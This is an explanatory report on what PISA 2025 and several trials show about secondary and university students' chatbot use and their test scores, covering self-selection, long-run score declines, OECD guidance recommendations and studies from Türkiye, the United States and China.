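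Researchers call this self-selection. Students choose whether to use chatbots, and users differ from non-users before chatbots have had time to affect them. If low achievement leads students to use chatbots, the relationship is called reverse causation.

The OECD itself says its results may reflect "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it". But neither the OECD's results nor Schleicher's remark about struggling students provides evidence that these students use chatbots more, and PISA did not ask students why they used them.

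Sarah (2026) was similarly cautious in *CAISE Notes*, the newsletter of a British research project on children and AI. Sarah took the new evidence to suggest that relying on AI leads to lower scores, but was less sure about lighter use, and listed access to the technology, technical knowledge and "many other things" as possible explanations. But self-selection could affect the results for heavy use too, since students may rely on a chatbot because they are already struggling.

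PISA's results on phone bans show why the direction of causation matters. On average across OECD countries, students in schools that ban phones score 4 points lower in science than other students, after accounting for socio-economic status. Countries where bans are more common also tend to have lower average scores. Few people would conclude that the bans harm learning, and the OECD suggests that low-performing systems may have been more likely to introduce them as a remedy. Similarly, students who are already struggling may be more likely to turn to chatbots for help.

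### How a gap can appear with no effect

Suppose chatbots have no effect on learning. Of 100 students, 50 would score 450 points in science with or without chatbots, and the other 50 would score 520. Suppose also that 70% of the weaker half use chatbots, compared with 30% of the stronger half.

| | Students who score 450 | Students who score 520 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 35 | 15 | 471 |
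| Non-users | 15 | 35 | 499 |

Users score 28 points lower than non-users, although no student's score would change if every chatbot disappeared. The gap depends only on how far apart the two kinds of student are and how unevenly they use chatbots:

*gap = 70 points × (0.70 − 0.30) = 28 points*

Here strong students make up 0.70 of non-users and 0.30 of users. If 60% of the weaker half and 40% of the stronger half used chatbots, the gap would be 14 points.

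Real students differ by more than this. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 points, the stronger half of students outscores the weaker half by about 160 points on average. A much smaller imbalance in chatbot use would then produce the same gap. If about 59% of the weaker half and 41% of the stronger half used chatbots, that would be enough, and a teacher might not notice the difference.

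The example proves only that self-selection could produce a gap of this size, and a mixture of causes could too. If usage were 60% and 40% in the original example, and using a chatbot also lowered a student's score by 14 points, the gap would again be 28 points, half from selection and half from chatbot use. PISA's published averages would be the same in both cases.

### What earlier test scores would reveal

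An earlier test would help to tell these cases apart. Suppose all 100 students had taken one before they first used a chatbot, and it had correctly identified the weaker and stronger halves. Researchers could then compare users with non-users within each half. If chatbots had no effect, users and non-users would both score 450 in the weaker half and 520 in the stronger half, so there would be no gap within either half. If chatbots lowered scores, users would score lower than non-users who had done equally well on the earlier test.

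PISA has no such scores. Some countries could in principle add results from their own national tests, but that is difficult for this age group. England normally tests pupils at the end of primary school. The English pupils who sat PISA 2025 would have taken those tests in 2020 or 2021, but the government cancelled the tests in both years because of the pandemic.

Earlier scores are also an imperfect guide to ability, because students have good and bad days. If the earlier test put one student in five in the wrong half, comparing users and non-users within each half would only reduce the 28-point gap to 19 points, even though chatbots still had no effect. Some strong students would be in the weaker half by mistake, and they would be less likely than the others there to use chatbots. A gap that remains after adjusting for earlier achievement may therefore still partly reflect self-selection,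 including in studies that follow students over time.

### Why family background does not account for the gap

Self-selection by family background would probably produce the opposite gap, since non-users tend to be more disadvantaged and frequent users more advantaged. Access is one likely reason for this pattern of use, because a student without a good device, a stable internet connection or a paid subscription has fewer chances to use a chatbot regularly.

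Adjusting for family background therefore tends to widen the non-users' lead, though this is less certain for drafting. The OECD describes the background of students who use chatbots for none of the four purposes. Students who never draft with a chatbot are a larger group, and many of them use one for something else, so their families may be closer to the average.

The pattern rules out the simplest version of the self-selection view, in which poorer students use chatbots more and score lower because they are poorer. For self-selection to explain the gap, weaker students must use chatbots more than stronger students from similar families. This is possible because scores vary widely among students from similar families. Socio-economic status is linked to only 12% of the variation in science scores, so the standard deviation among students with the same ESCS is still about 94 points, compared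 with 100 for all students.

### Help seeking, motivation and curiosity

The OECD also compared users and non-users on how readily they seek help, how motivated they are to learn for its own sake, and how curious they are. The last column below rests on the assumption that students with more of each quality tend to score higher, which is plausible but does not follow from the comparison.

| | What the OECD found | Likely effect on the comparison of scores |
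|---|---|---|
| Help seeking, by use for specific tasks | Non-users seek more help than rare users. Among users, weekly and daily users generally seek the most | Lowers rare users' scores |
| Help seeking, by use "to help me learn" | Weekly and daily users seek more help than everyone else | Raises frequent users' scores |
| Motivation to learn | Generally highest among weekly users, and similarly high among students who never summarise or draft with a chatbot | Lowers the scores of rare and daily users, at least for summarising and drafting |
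| Curiosity | Higher among daily users than among rare users. Non-users vary by purpose | Raises daily users' scores |

These differences fit the low scores of rare users, who would probably score below average even if chatbots did not exist.

The evidence is mixed for students who draft with a chatbot every day. Lost practice could explain why they score low despite their curiosity and their families' advantages. But they also seem less motivated to learn than weekly users or non-users, which could explain part of the gap. The OECD does not say how many points of the gap any of these attitudes could explain.

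It is also unclear whether low motivation leads students to use chatbots or results from using them. A student who gets used to having a chatbot write essays may lose interest in writing them. If that loss of interest lowers the student's scores, adjusting for motivation would hide part of the chatbot's effect. The OECD similarly asks whether curious students are drawn to chatbots or chatbots make students more curious.

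The way students fill in questionnaires may create some of these patterns too. Some students tend to choose the strongest answer to any question, so they might report using chatbots every day and being very curious without being unusual in either respect.

### Comparing whole countries

A chart in Schleicher's overview compares education systems instead of students. It plots each system's average science score against an index of chatbot use that combines the four questions. Systems where students use chatbots more tend to have lower scores.

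The relationship is weak. In the chart, differences in chatbot use account for 16% of the variation in average scores between systems (R² = 0.16). Students in Singapore use chatbots often and score 560 on average, second only to the four Chinese regions. Students in Japan (538) and Estonia (527) use them less often and also do very well. The OECD notes that use varies more among high-scoring systems than among low-scoring ones, and thinks national policies may partly explain this.

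Even a strong relationship between countries would be little help in predicting how individual students do. Thailand's students, for example, use chatbots a lot and have a low average score, which helps make the line slope downwards. Within Thailand, however, students who draft with a chatbot at least once a week score 24 points higher than their classmates. Anyone who used the chart to predict which Thai students do better would get the answer backwards, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

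Countries also differ in wealth, teacher training and much else, and most of the differences in their scores predate chatbots. Thailand was already about 150 points behind Singapore in 2022. Reverse causation is possible here too, and the OECD suggests that low-performing systems may have adopted AI faster to make up for their weaknesses.

Chatbot use explains far less than 16% of the variation in students' scores, although the 16% figure is also easy to misread that way. If half of all students used chatbots and scored 20 points lower than the other half, use would account for only about 1% of the variation.

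### Whether chatbots can explain falling scores

Education International blames falling results partly on AI. This is a claim about changes over time, and PISA has much better evidence on such changes than on the gap between users and non-users. The table below shows the average scores of 35 OECD countries with comparable results. Most of the figures come from the national report for England. The reading scores for 2015 and 2018 are calculated from the falls of 28 and 25 points that Schleicher reports.

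| | 2015 | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 | Part of the fall that came by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 491 | 489 | 487 | 484 | 4 of 7 points |
| Reading | 491 | 488 | 477 | 463 | 14 of 28 points |
| Mathematics | 487 | 490 | 475 | 465 | 12 of 22 points |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after most students had taken that year's test. At least half of the fall in each subject therefore came too early for chatbots to have caused it.

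The decline also began well before 2015 in two of the three subjects. According to the OECD, science scores peaked in 2009 and reading scores in 2012, while mathematics held steady until 2018 and then dropped sharply. For Reuters, Thomas (2026), in *Teen reading slumps to worst this century*, put the fall in reading at 35 points, from 501 in 2012 to 466 in 2025. (The 2025 figure differs slightly from the one in the table, probably because long-term comparisons cover fewer countries.)

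Younger children's results support the same conclusion. PIRLS, an international reading test taken mainly by 9- and 10-year-olds, was given in 2016 and 2021, both before ChatGPT was released. Schleicher reports that falls in PIRLS scores foreshadowed most of the falls in PISA reading scores, which suggests some of the causes lie in early childhood or primary school.

The length of pandemic school closures does not predict which countries' scores fell, although the pandemic is another popular explanation for the declines. Sweden did not close its schools between February and June 2020, yet its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Schools in Colombia and Costa Rica closed for around 20 weeks, but Colombia's score fell by 9 points and Costa Rica's did not change significantly.

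### Hasty reading

The OECD calls an answer "hasty" if it is both quick and wrong. Between 2018 and 2025, the rate of hasty reading nearly doubled to 9%. On a separate set of simple questions that measure reading fluency, the share of students who read hastily rose from almost 7% to 11%. Students also left fewer questions unanswered at the end of the test, which suggests that more of them now guess and move on.

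The published figures compare 2018 with 2025, so they do not show how much of the rise came after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots may have contributed, since they supply an answer at once and spare students the slow reading, but a related decline started earlier. Between 2018 and 2022, students' success rates fell most on questions that required them to evaluate a text or combine information from several places, the skills that people now fear chatbots will weaken.

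Schleicher mentions social media as a possible cause of hasty reading, though he says the OECD cannot be sure. The share of students who spend more than an hour a day browsing social networks has risen by almost six percentage points since 2022. Hasty reading increased by more than ten points in Kosovo, the Dominican Republic and Bulgaria, where students also report more digital distraction than the OECD average.

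Some of the change may have little to do with reading ability, since students in most countries said they put less effort into the 2025 test than students had in 2022 or 2018. Tiredness during the test seems less important. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* reports that in most countries students did only modestly worse on the same science questions when these came at the end of the test.

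In its main discussion of why reading declined, the OECD also points to less reading for pleasure, more disruption in class and more absence from school. On average across OECD countries, the share of fourth-grade pupils who miss school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. The discussion does not list chatbots among the causes.

### The decline since 2022

Chatbots could still have worsened a decline that was already under way. Reading scores fell by as much in the three years after 2022 as in the seven years before, so something may have sped up the decline.

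Many students had little time to be affected, however. Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork* reports Pew Research Center surveys in which only 13% of American teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024. K-12 Dive, an American education news site, reports that reading scores in the United States fell by 14 points after 2022. Mathematics scores had already fallen by 13 points by then and have not changed significantly since. If chatbots were the main cause, it would be odd for reading scores to fall so much after 2022 while mathematics scores barely changed.

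If chatbots had caused the whole 20-point gap in science scores between users and non-users, their spread since 2022 should have lowered the average score by 20 points multiplied by the share of students who use them. At least 29% of students in OECD countries draft with a chatbot every week, and at most 86% ever do. The average should therefore have fallen by 6 to 17 points, but it fell by only 3. Unless recovery from the pandemic raised scores and hid part of the damage, as supporters of the harm view could argue, most of the gap must have another cause.

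Nor did science scores fall in the places where chatbots are most popular. Of the ten countries and economies where more than 40% of students draft with a chatbot every week, nine have comparable science scores for 2022:

| | Change in science score, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | +26 |
| Saudi Arabia | +23 |
| Thailand | +23 |
| Türkiye | +18 |
| Philippines | +17 |
| Mongolia | +12 |
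| Ukrainian regions | −1 |
| Macao | −2 |
| Singapore | −2 |

This does not show that chatbots raised scores, since most of the places that improved started from a low level and several had been improving for years. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots are a main cause of falling scores around the world.

Advantaged students tend to use chatbots more, and their scores have recently fallen further than those of disadvantaged students, which fits the idea that chatbots cause harm. Between 2022 and 2025, advantaged students' reading scores in OECD countries fell by 20 points, compared with 4 points for disadvantaged students. In science, advantaged students lost 8 points while disadvantaged students' scores remained stable. Changes in reading habits or in attitudes to school could have produced the same pattern if they affected richer families more. PISA tested different students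 in 2022 and 2025, so researchers cannot use it to check whether the advantaged students who took up chatbots lost more ground than those who did not.

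## The view that purpose, amount and guidance decide the outcome

The OECD's main interpretation of its results is that the outcome depends on how students use chatbots, for example whether a student asks one to explain why ice floats or to write the whole lab report. It argues that digital tools can support learning when students use them purposefully and in moderation, but that too much use, or use without guidance, can distract students and make them engage less deeply.

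In the OECD's press release, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann says AI can strengthen learning "only when used purposefully and not as a substitute for attention, effort and understanding". Schleicher calls generative AI "an amplifier" of good and bad habits.

The OECD made a similar argument about computers in 2015, long before ChatGPT. It reported that students with greater access to digital devices did no better, and stressed that schools had to use the devices well. Schools in OECD countries now have nine computers for every ten students, up from six in 2012, yet the OECD still finds no association between the number of computers per student and science scores.

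On this view, students learn less when they hand over their schoolwork to chatbots, but chatbots can also help them learn. In the earlier example, Maya learned little because a chatbot wrote her summary. If she had written her own and then asked the chatbot which points she had missed, she would have done the same work as Tom and received feedback as well. It is unclear whether enough students use chatbots this way for it to show in their scores.

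### Chatbot use and time on digital devices

Hong suggests there may be a "Goldilocks effect", in which moderate chatbot use works best. The scores among users fit that pattern, but for the specific tasks, non-users score higher still. Treating the averages as advice would therefore mean recommending no chatbot use for those tasks.

The results for chatbot use "to help me learn" support the view more, but even there weekly users do only as well as students who don't use a chatbot.

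The OECD sees the same pattern in the time students spend on digital devices at school, which averages 1.7 hours a day for learning and 1.1 hours for leisure. Heavy users score lower in all four rows of this table, but the position of non-users varies:

| | Highest science scores | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Devices for learning at school | Up to 5 hours a day | Lower than moderate users |
| Devices for leisure at school | Up to 1 hour a day | Lower than light users |
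| Chatbots "to help me learn" | Non-users and weekly users | Level with weekly users |
| Chatbots for specific tasks | Non-users | Higher than all users |

The OECD suggests that students who never use devices for learning at school may attend schools that have too few devices or are poorly prepared to use them. If so, their low scores are weak evidence that devices help.

Students who report spending up to an hour a day on games or social media at school score higher in science than those who report none, but the games and social media are unlikely to be the cause. The most likely explanation is some other difference between the two groups. For example, students who report none may more often attend schools that ban phones, where scores are slightly lower. Because leisure use can show a hump-shaped curve without improving scores, a similar curve for chatbots is weak evidence that moderate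 use helps.

Heavy leisure use of devices at school is associated with very low scores. According to Schleicher, students who spend up to an hour a day on it score 72 points higher than those who spend five to seven hours, after accounting for the background of students and schools. If 20 points equal a year of learning, the gap is more than three and a half years, which is too much to blame on devices alone. Only 2% of students report five to seven hours, which would fill most of a school day. Some of them have probably given up on lessons, and others may not have answered seriously.

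### How organised students could produce the curve

A student who plans ahead might use a chatbot once a week for a difficult topic and do everything else alone. A less organised classmate might forget about chatbots for months, or use one every night because the homework is due the next morning. If organised students score higher for other reasons, moderate users will have a higher average than rare or heavy users even if chatbots have no effect.

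Suppose that 30 of 100 chatbot users are organised and would score 520 without chatbots, while the other 70 would score 470:

| | Organised students | Other students | Average if chatbots have no effect | Average if chatbots lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare users | 6 | 24 | 480 | 480 |
| Moderate users | 20 | 20 | 495 | 490 |
| Daily users | 4 | 26 | 477 | 467 |

The last column shows the average scores if moderate use lowers a student's score by 5 points and daily use lowers it by 10. Moderate users still have the highest average, although every one of them would have scored higher without a chatbot.

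Some evidence supports this explanation. Weekly users are generally the most motivated to learn, and students who set themselves goals tend to score higher in science. Schleicher reports that 83% of goal setters say they like to learn new things, compared with 57% of students who are less inclined to set goals. Only 37% of students plan their approach to studying often or very often.

Other results fit this view less well. The OECD found that students who spend more time on digital devices overall set themselves slightly more goals. Among students who use a chatbot "to help me learn", daily users are about as motivated as weekly users but score lower, so motivation alone cannot explain the difference. Daily use may do some harm, or daily users may struggle more with the material and need more help.

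### Why the curve cannot give a safe dose

The PISA results cannot establish how often a 15-year-old can safely use a chatbot, partly because of the answer options. Students could choose "about once or twice a week" or "every day or almost every day", with nothing in between. A student who used a chatbot three or four days a week had no accurate answer to give, so the results cannot show where in that range scores start to fall.

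The meaning of "moderate" also varies between comparisons. Moderate use of a chatbot to summarise a text means at most twice a week, but the OECD's "limited or moderate" range for using digital devices to learn at school extends to five hours a day. Rare users had low scores, so less use is not always associated with a higher score.

Even a precise curve would compare different students. A daily user who cuts back to once a week does not automatically gain a weekly user's motivation or study habits. The effect of cutting back also depends on what the student does instead. Someone who starts writing their own drafts will probably learn more, but someone who used the chatbot for explanations and now gets none may learn less.

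Advice about what students should use chatbots for has a firmer basis than advice about how often to use them. Experiments that did not involve chatbots show that students learn by recalling material and writing about it. That is a good reason for students not to hand those tasks to a chatbot, however PISA scores vary with frequency of use.

### Lessons in judging AI-generated information

The OECD's evidence on guidance comes mainly from a question about whether students had to assess the quality of AI-generated information in their lessons. A teacher might hand out a chatbot's account of photosynthesis and ask the class to find the mistakes. About six in ten students had done such tasks, with national figures ranging from 31% to more than 80%. Of these students, 46% did so sometimes, 33% often and 22% very often, so only about a third of all students did so often or very often. More students,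 about eight in ten, have lessons in judging information found online.

Among students who had lessons in judging AI output, those who used a chatbot "to help me learn" at least once a week scored slightly higher than both non-users and those who used one about twice a month or less. According to the OECD's press release, these frequent users also tended to do better than frequent users without such lessons. The comparison with non-users is the best evidence in PISA for the OECD's view, because it is one of the few in which chatbot users scored higher.

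Family background could explain much of this lead. Frequent users tend to come from more advantaged families, and advantaged students are also more likely to have the lessons. The OECD does not say that it adjusted the scores in this comparison for socio-economic status. A quarter-unit difference on the ESCS index corresponds to about 9 points, which could account for a slight lead.

A footnote to the OECD's analysis further weakens the evidence. After accounting for the socio-economic profile of students and schools, the OECD found no association, on average, between lessons in judging AI output and science scores. But lessons in judging online information were associated with higher scores, however often students used chatbots.

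The footnote may not contradict the main finding. Perhaps the lessons help only students who often use chatbots to learn, and the benefit is too small to show in an average of all students. Or perhaps the frequent users' lead comes mostly from their family background, and adjusting for background would remove it. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The OECD suggests that judging AI output is harder to learn, because students need both general critical reading skills and an understanding of how AI systems produce information. Other explanations are possible. Schools have taught students to check websites for much longer, so teachers may be better at teaching it. The PISA science test also requires students to decide whether to trust a source, which is close to what they practise in these lessons. Most students have had lessons in checking online information,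 so those who have not may attend weaker schools or have missed more classes.

The OECD acknowledges that its results cannot establish cause, but says they show the potential of teaching students to think critically about AI. It also argues that giving students more access to AI tools is unlikely to help without guidance on how to use them. The footnote suggests that guidance may not raise science scores either, at least in the form most schools offered in 2025. Somewhat better evidence supports teaching students to check sources of every kind.

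### The divide in access to guidance

Disadvantaged students are less likely to have lessons in judging AI-generated information. The OECD warns that this risks "a growing AI divide". Earlier concern about digital divides was mostly about who had a computer or an internet connection, but this divide would also depend on who learns to use the technology well.

Disadvantaged students are also less likely to use chatbots, though it is not clear that this holds them back. Non-users do well in PISA, and the OECD concludes that students did not need AI to succeed, at least in 2025. The greater worry is disadvantaged students who do use chatbots but have never learned to question the answers.

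Schools with more disadvantaged students may find it harder to provide this guidance. Their principals say their schools are less prepared to teach with digital devices. Distraction is also more common in these schools, where 31% of students say devices distract their classmates in most or every science lesson, compared with 26% in advantaged schools.

If lessons in judging AI output improve learning, their uneven spread will widen the gap between rich and poor students. Otherwise, the uneven spread will have little effect on science scores, but students who don't get the lessons may still be more likely to believe a chatbot's mistakes outside school.

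### What the OECD recommends

Schleicher calls on governments to issue clear guidelines on when, where and how schools should use AI. He wants them to cover AI's value for teaching, the ages at which it is appropriate, academic integrity, data privacy, transparency and bias. He recommends the OECD-EU AI Literacy Framework and the OECD's work on using generative AI effectively in education as starting points. He advises teachers and students to use AI with caution until there is stronger evidence that it routinely improves results.

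He also calls for substantial training, since teachers who lack support may either rely on AI too much or reject useful applications. Many schools do not yet have well-prepared teachers. On average across OECD countries, 75% of students attend schools whose principals say that teachers have the skills to teach with digital devices. The figure is below 56% in France, Brazil, Argentina, Costa Rica and Morocco. The OECD reports that principals' confidence in these skills fell in many countries between 2022 and 2025, and suggests that the arrival of generative AI may have contributed to schools feeling less prepared.

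Thailand has the highest share of students in schools whose principals say teachers have these skills. It is also one of the places where students who often draft with a chatbot outscore their classmates. That fits the idea that guidance matters, but Thailand is only one country, and principals may overrate their own staff.

Written rules have so far shown little sign of raising scores. In OECD countries, 71% of students attend schools with formal guidelines on using digital devices in particular subjects. On average, these students score the same in science as other students, before and after accounting for socio-economic status. The guidelines may still affect behaviour. In schools with guidelines but no phone ban, 29% of students report frequent distraction by devices in science lessons, compared with 32% in schools with neither. These results are only a rough guide to what rules on chatbots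 would achieve, because the guidelines cover devices in general and schools with more problems may be more likely to adopt them.

### National and district policies

Singapore and Estonia both do very well in PISA but have taken different approaches to digital learning. The OECD describes Singapore's policy as large-scale and comprehensive, and notes that it explicitly includes AI tools. Estonia's policies are less comprehensive, and its students use chatbots for schoolwork less often. The OECD collected this information for PISA 2025, so it may not reflect more recent changes.

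Neither approach has an obvious advantage in the results. Between 2022 and 2025, Singapore's science score fell by 2 points and Estonia's rose by 1. National policy also doesn't fully explain how much students use chatbots. Chinese Taipei has had a large-scale policy on digital learning since 2021, but its students use chatbots relatively little.

Some American school districts have restricted access to AI tools. The Star reports that New York City, the largest district, banned them for elementary and middle school students for the school year that began in September 2026. Most of these students are younger than those who take PISA, so the chatbot results are not direct evidence of whether the ban will help them. Younger children may have more basic skills left to practise, which is an argument for caution, but PISA did not test this.

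The Bend-La Pine district in Oregon chooses AI tools that support teaching and protect students' privacy, according to *Global Study Links Heavy AI Use to Lower Student Scores* (McNamara, 2026). All other generative AI tools are "categorically restricted and inaccessible on student devices". The district says the tools it allows enhance creativity, support skill development and stimulate critical thinking.

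This policy controls which tools students use at school more than how often they use them. Its success therefore depends on whether the approved tools teach better than an ordinary chatbot, which trials of AI tutors can help answer. The policy is also limited because students can still open ChatGPT on a phone or a family computer.

McNamara mentions the policy alongside the PISA results but does not say that one led to the other. McNamara also writes that, according to the OECD, moderate use "improves performance in some subjects". The OECD found only that moderate users had higher science scores than some other users. A district that set a weekly allowance because of McNamara's claim would be relying on an effect that PISA did not measure.

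## Whether chatbot use causes lower scores

Randomised trials can separate the effect of chatbots from other differences between students who use them and students who don't. Long-term studies can also help by tracking whether students' scores change after they start using a chatbot.

Both kinds of study need an unaided test. A student with a chatbot open can answer questions correctly without having learned anything.

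Students who had used an ordinary chatbot scored lower than other students on unaided tests in some studies, about the same in several, and higher in the rest. The clearest signs of harm come from two large studies of secondary school students, one in Türkiye and one in China. In both, students could get full answers from the chatbot.

### A trial in a Turkish high school

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested what happened when high school students practised mathematics with a chatbot and then lost access to it. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the experiment in detail.

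Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty 9th-, 10th- and 11th-grade classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics curriculum. Each session had three parts:

1. A teacher reviewed a topic that the class had already studied and solved examples on the board.
2. Students worked through practice problems.
3. Students took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

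Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to try. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three groups for the practice period:

- The control group had textbooks and notes but no laptops.
- The "GPT Base" group had laptops with a chat window much like ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4. The chatbot had the text of the current problem and an instruction to act as a tutor, but it could give away the answer.
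- The "GPT Tutor" group used the same model with extra instructions. These contained the correct solution and the mistakes that teachers expected, and told the chatbot to give hints without the answer.

The table shows average marks out of 100, after allowing for differences in earlier grades, teachers and markers.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
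| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower in the exam. The 17% is relative to the control group's low average, so the loss was 5.4 marks out of 100, or 0.19 of a standard deviation. Given the margin of error, it could be between 1 and 10 marks.

Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the control group during practice but about the same on the exam, so the tutoring version avoided the harm.

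GPT Base, which used GPT-4, was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Its mistakes might have misled students, or students might have relied on it so much that they never learned the method. To find out which, the researchers compared problems that the chatbot usually got right with problems it usually got wrong. Its logical errors sharply lowered students' practice scores but made little difference to their scores on the matching exam problems. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch". Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?"

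Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than they had.

Absences were similar across the groups, so they do not explain the result. The control group had no laptops, but the GPT Tutor group had them and did not fall behind, so distraction from laptops is an unlikely explanation too.

The result may not apply elsewhere, because the trial covered one subject in one school and lasted six hours in total. Students took each exam straight after practising, so the trial did not measure how much they remembered later. The chatbot also had each problem already loaded, which made it unusually easy to ask for the answer.

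GPT-4 was released in 2023, and current chatbots rarely make mistakes in school mathematics. A more accurate chatbot would raise practice scores further, but it might not reduce the harm. If students learn less because they skip the work, greater accuracy would give them even less reason to do it.

### Trials with university students

A more recent trial found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. The students allowed to use it had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open in a browser tab, and about two-thirds used it.

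All the students then answered five questions without help. About a week later they returned for ten more questions and a second essay, also without help.

| | Without AI access | With AI access | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, same day | 56.3% correct | 63.5% correct | 0.28 |
| Second test, a week later | 50.0% correct | 53.9% correct | 0.21 |

The AI group's second essay was also better, by 0.24 of a standard deviation, although nobody could use AI to write it.

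These gains are small and uncertain. Each is less than half a question, and the gain a week later narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some students, more of them in the AI group, broke the rules during the first test. Excluding them reduces the gain on that test to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers identify them. No one broke the rules in the second test.

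The experiment also held study time almost constant. Students who finished the task early could not leave, and most used the full 35 minutes. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, a student can use a chatbot to finish in ten minutes and do something else. Contractor and Reyes therefore caution that their result does not mean widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

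Chat logs from the trial show that, among students who used AI, 61% only worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, 9% only had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. The students who only had it do the work wrote essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better with AI, but that advantage was gone a week later. Their test scores were also below the control group's at that point, though not significantly. These results fit the idea that the outcome depends on how students use chatbots, but this group was only about six people, and they chose for themselves how to use AI.

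The participants were university students with high admission test scores. They probably had more practice than most 15-year-olds at studying alone and noticing when they had not understood something.

### Other trials of ordinary chatbots

Contractor and Reyes also compare their results with those of 14 earlier trials, including the Turkish one. In all of them, students took the tests without AI. On average, students who had previously used AI scored 0.19 of a standard deviation higher than those who had not, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29.

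That average combines very different uses of chatbots, some of them far from a student using ChatGPT alone at home. Some trials used chatbots designed to teach, and in a Nigerian trial students practised English with a chatbot in after-school classes led by teachers.

The three largest trials of ordinary chatbots, including the Turkish trial, show no gain. In another, by Franco and colleagues (2026), 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto, most with access to ChatGPT. Those with unrestricted access did not score detectably higher than students who could only browse the web (the difference was 0.04 of a standard deviation). In the third, by Bassner and colleagues (2026), programming students in Munich did a 90-minute exercise. Students with ChatGPT did better on the exercise but learned no more than students without AI.

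The largest gains come from smaller trials with medical and dental students. Gan and colleagues (2024) found that, among 110 medical students, those who revised for a week with ChatGPT scored 0.40 of a standard deviation higher than those who used ordinary internet resources. In a trial by Kavadella and colleagues (2024) with 70 dental students, those who used ChatGPT scored 0.52 of a standard deviation higher than those who searched the literature. Huang and colleagues (2025) found a gain of 0.67 in practical skills among 187 dental students who used ChatGPT as well as training videos.

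The contrast has two likely explanations. Small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so the published ones tend to exaggerate benefits. Also, ChatGPT mainly replaced or supplemented other sources of information for the medical and dental students, whereas in Türkiye it could replace the problem-solving that students were supposed to practise.

Only one other trial on the list let school-age learners get complete solutions from an AI tool. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, some of whom could use Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Codex improved its users' work during training by 1.67 standard deviations. On an unaided test right after training, the two groups did about equally well. A week later, the Codex group was marginally ahead on one type of task. With so few learners, the trial could easily have missed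 a loss as large as the one in Türkiye.

### A long-term study in China

None of these trials lasted long enough to show what happens when students use chatbots month after month. The best evidence on that comes from a county of more than a million people in central China. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) combined the school records of 26,811 students there in grades 7 to 12 with a survey about when each student started using generative AI.

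The records run from September 2022 to June 2025. They contain scores from monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects, entrance exam scores for some year groups, and scores and completion times for weekly homework. Almost no students used AI at the start, but around 80% did by the end. Students chose their own tools, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and used them however they liked.

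#### How the study compares users with non-users

Suppose AI users average 90 points on an exam and non-users average 100. A one-off test like PISA would show only the 10-point gap. If the users also averaged 90 before they started using AI, and non-users 100, AI probably made no difference. If both groups averaged 100 before then, the users' average fell by 10 points after they started.

Strömberg and colleagues use this logic, which economists call "difference-in-differences":

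*effect of AI = change in users' scores − change in non-users' scores*

The researchers grouped students by the month they started using AI and measured how each group's scores changed from the month before they started. They then subtracted the change over the same period among students who had still not used AI by June 2025. This removes the effect of any lasting differences between the two groups, such as ability or family background, and of anything that affects everyone, such as a harder exam.

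The results six to ten months after students started were:

| | Change compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Homework scores | 18% higher |
| Time per homework assignment | 19 minutes less (from 64 to about 45) |
| Monthly exam scores | 20% lower |

Exam scores fell for about six months after students started using chatbots and then levelled off. The fall averaged 13% over the whole period, including those first six months.

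#### What "20% lower" means

The researchers set the average score of students who were not yet using AI at 100, so a fall of 20% takes an average student from 100 to 80. If the average student got 70 marks in an exam, an otherwise similar AI user would get 56. The 20% fall is unrelated to the difference of 20 score points in PISA, which is much smaller.

The fall is 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put an average student behind about 92% of students. It is this large partly because it is measured on each student's average across all subjects. Strong and weak subjects partly cancel out, so students' averages differ less than their scores in a single subject, and the same loss equals more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, scores fell by 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations, which would put an average student behind about 80% of others.

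Even 0.84 is very large for education research. Contractor and Reyes cite Kraft (2020), who reviewed 747 randomised trials in education and found a median effect of 0.10.

Strömberg and colleagues point out that their result resembles the 17% loss in Türkiye, but only the percentages are similar. Marks in the Turkish exam were low and widely spread, so a 17% loss was only 0.19 of a standard deviation. In standard deviations, the loss in mathematics in China was more than four times as large.

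#### The entrance exams

Students who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24% lower on the high school entrance exam (the *zhongkao*) and 18% lower on the college entrance exam (the *gaokao*). These exams cover several years of material, which may explain why the losses took longer to appear.

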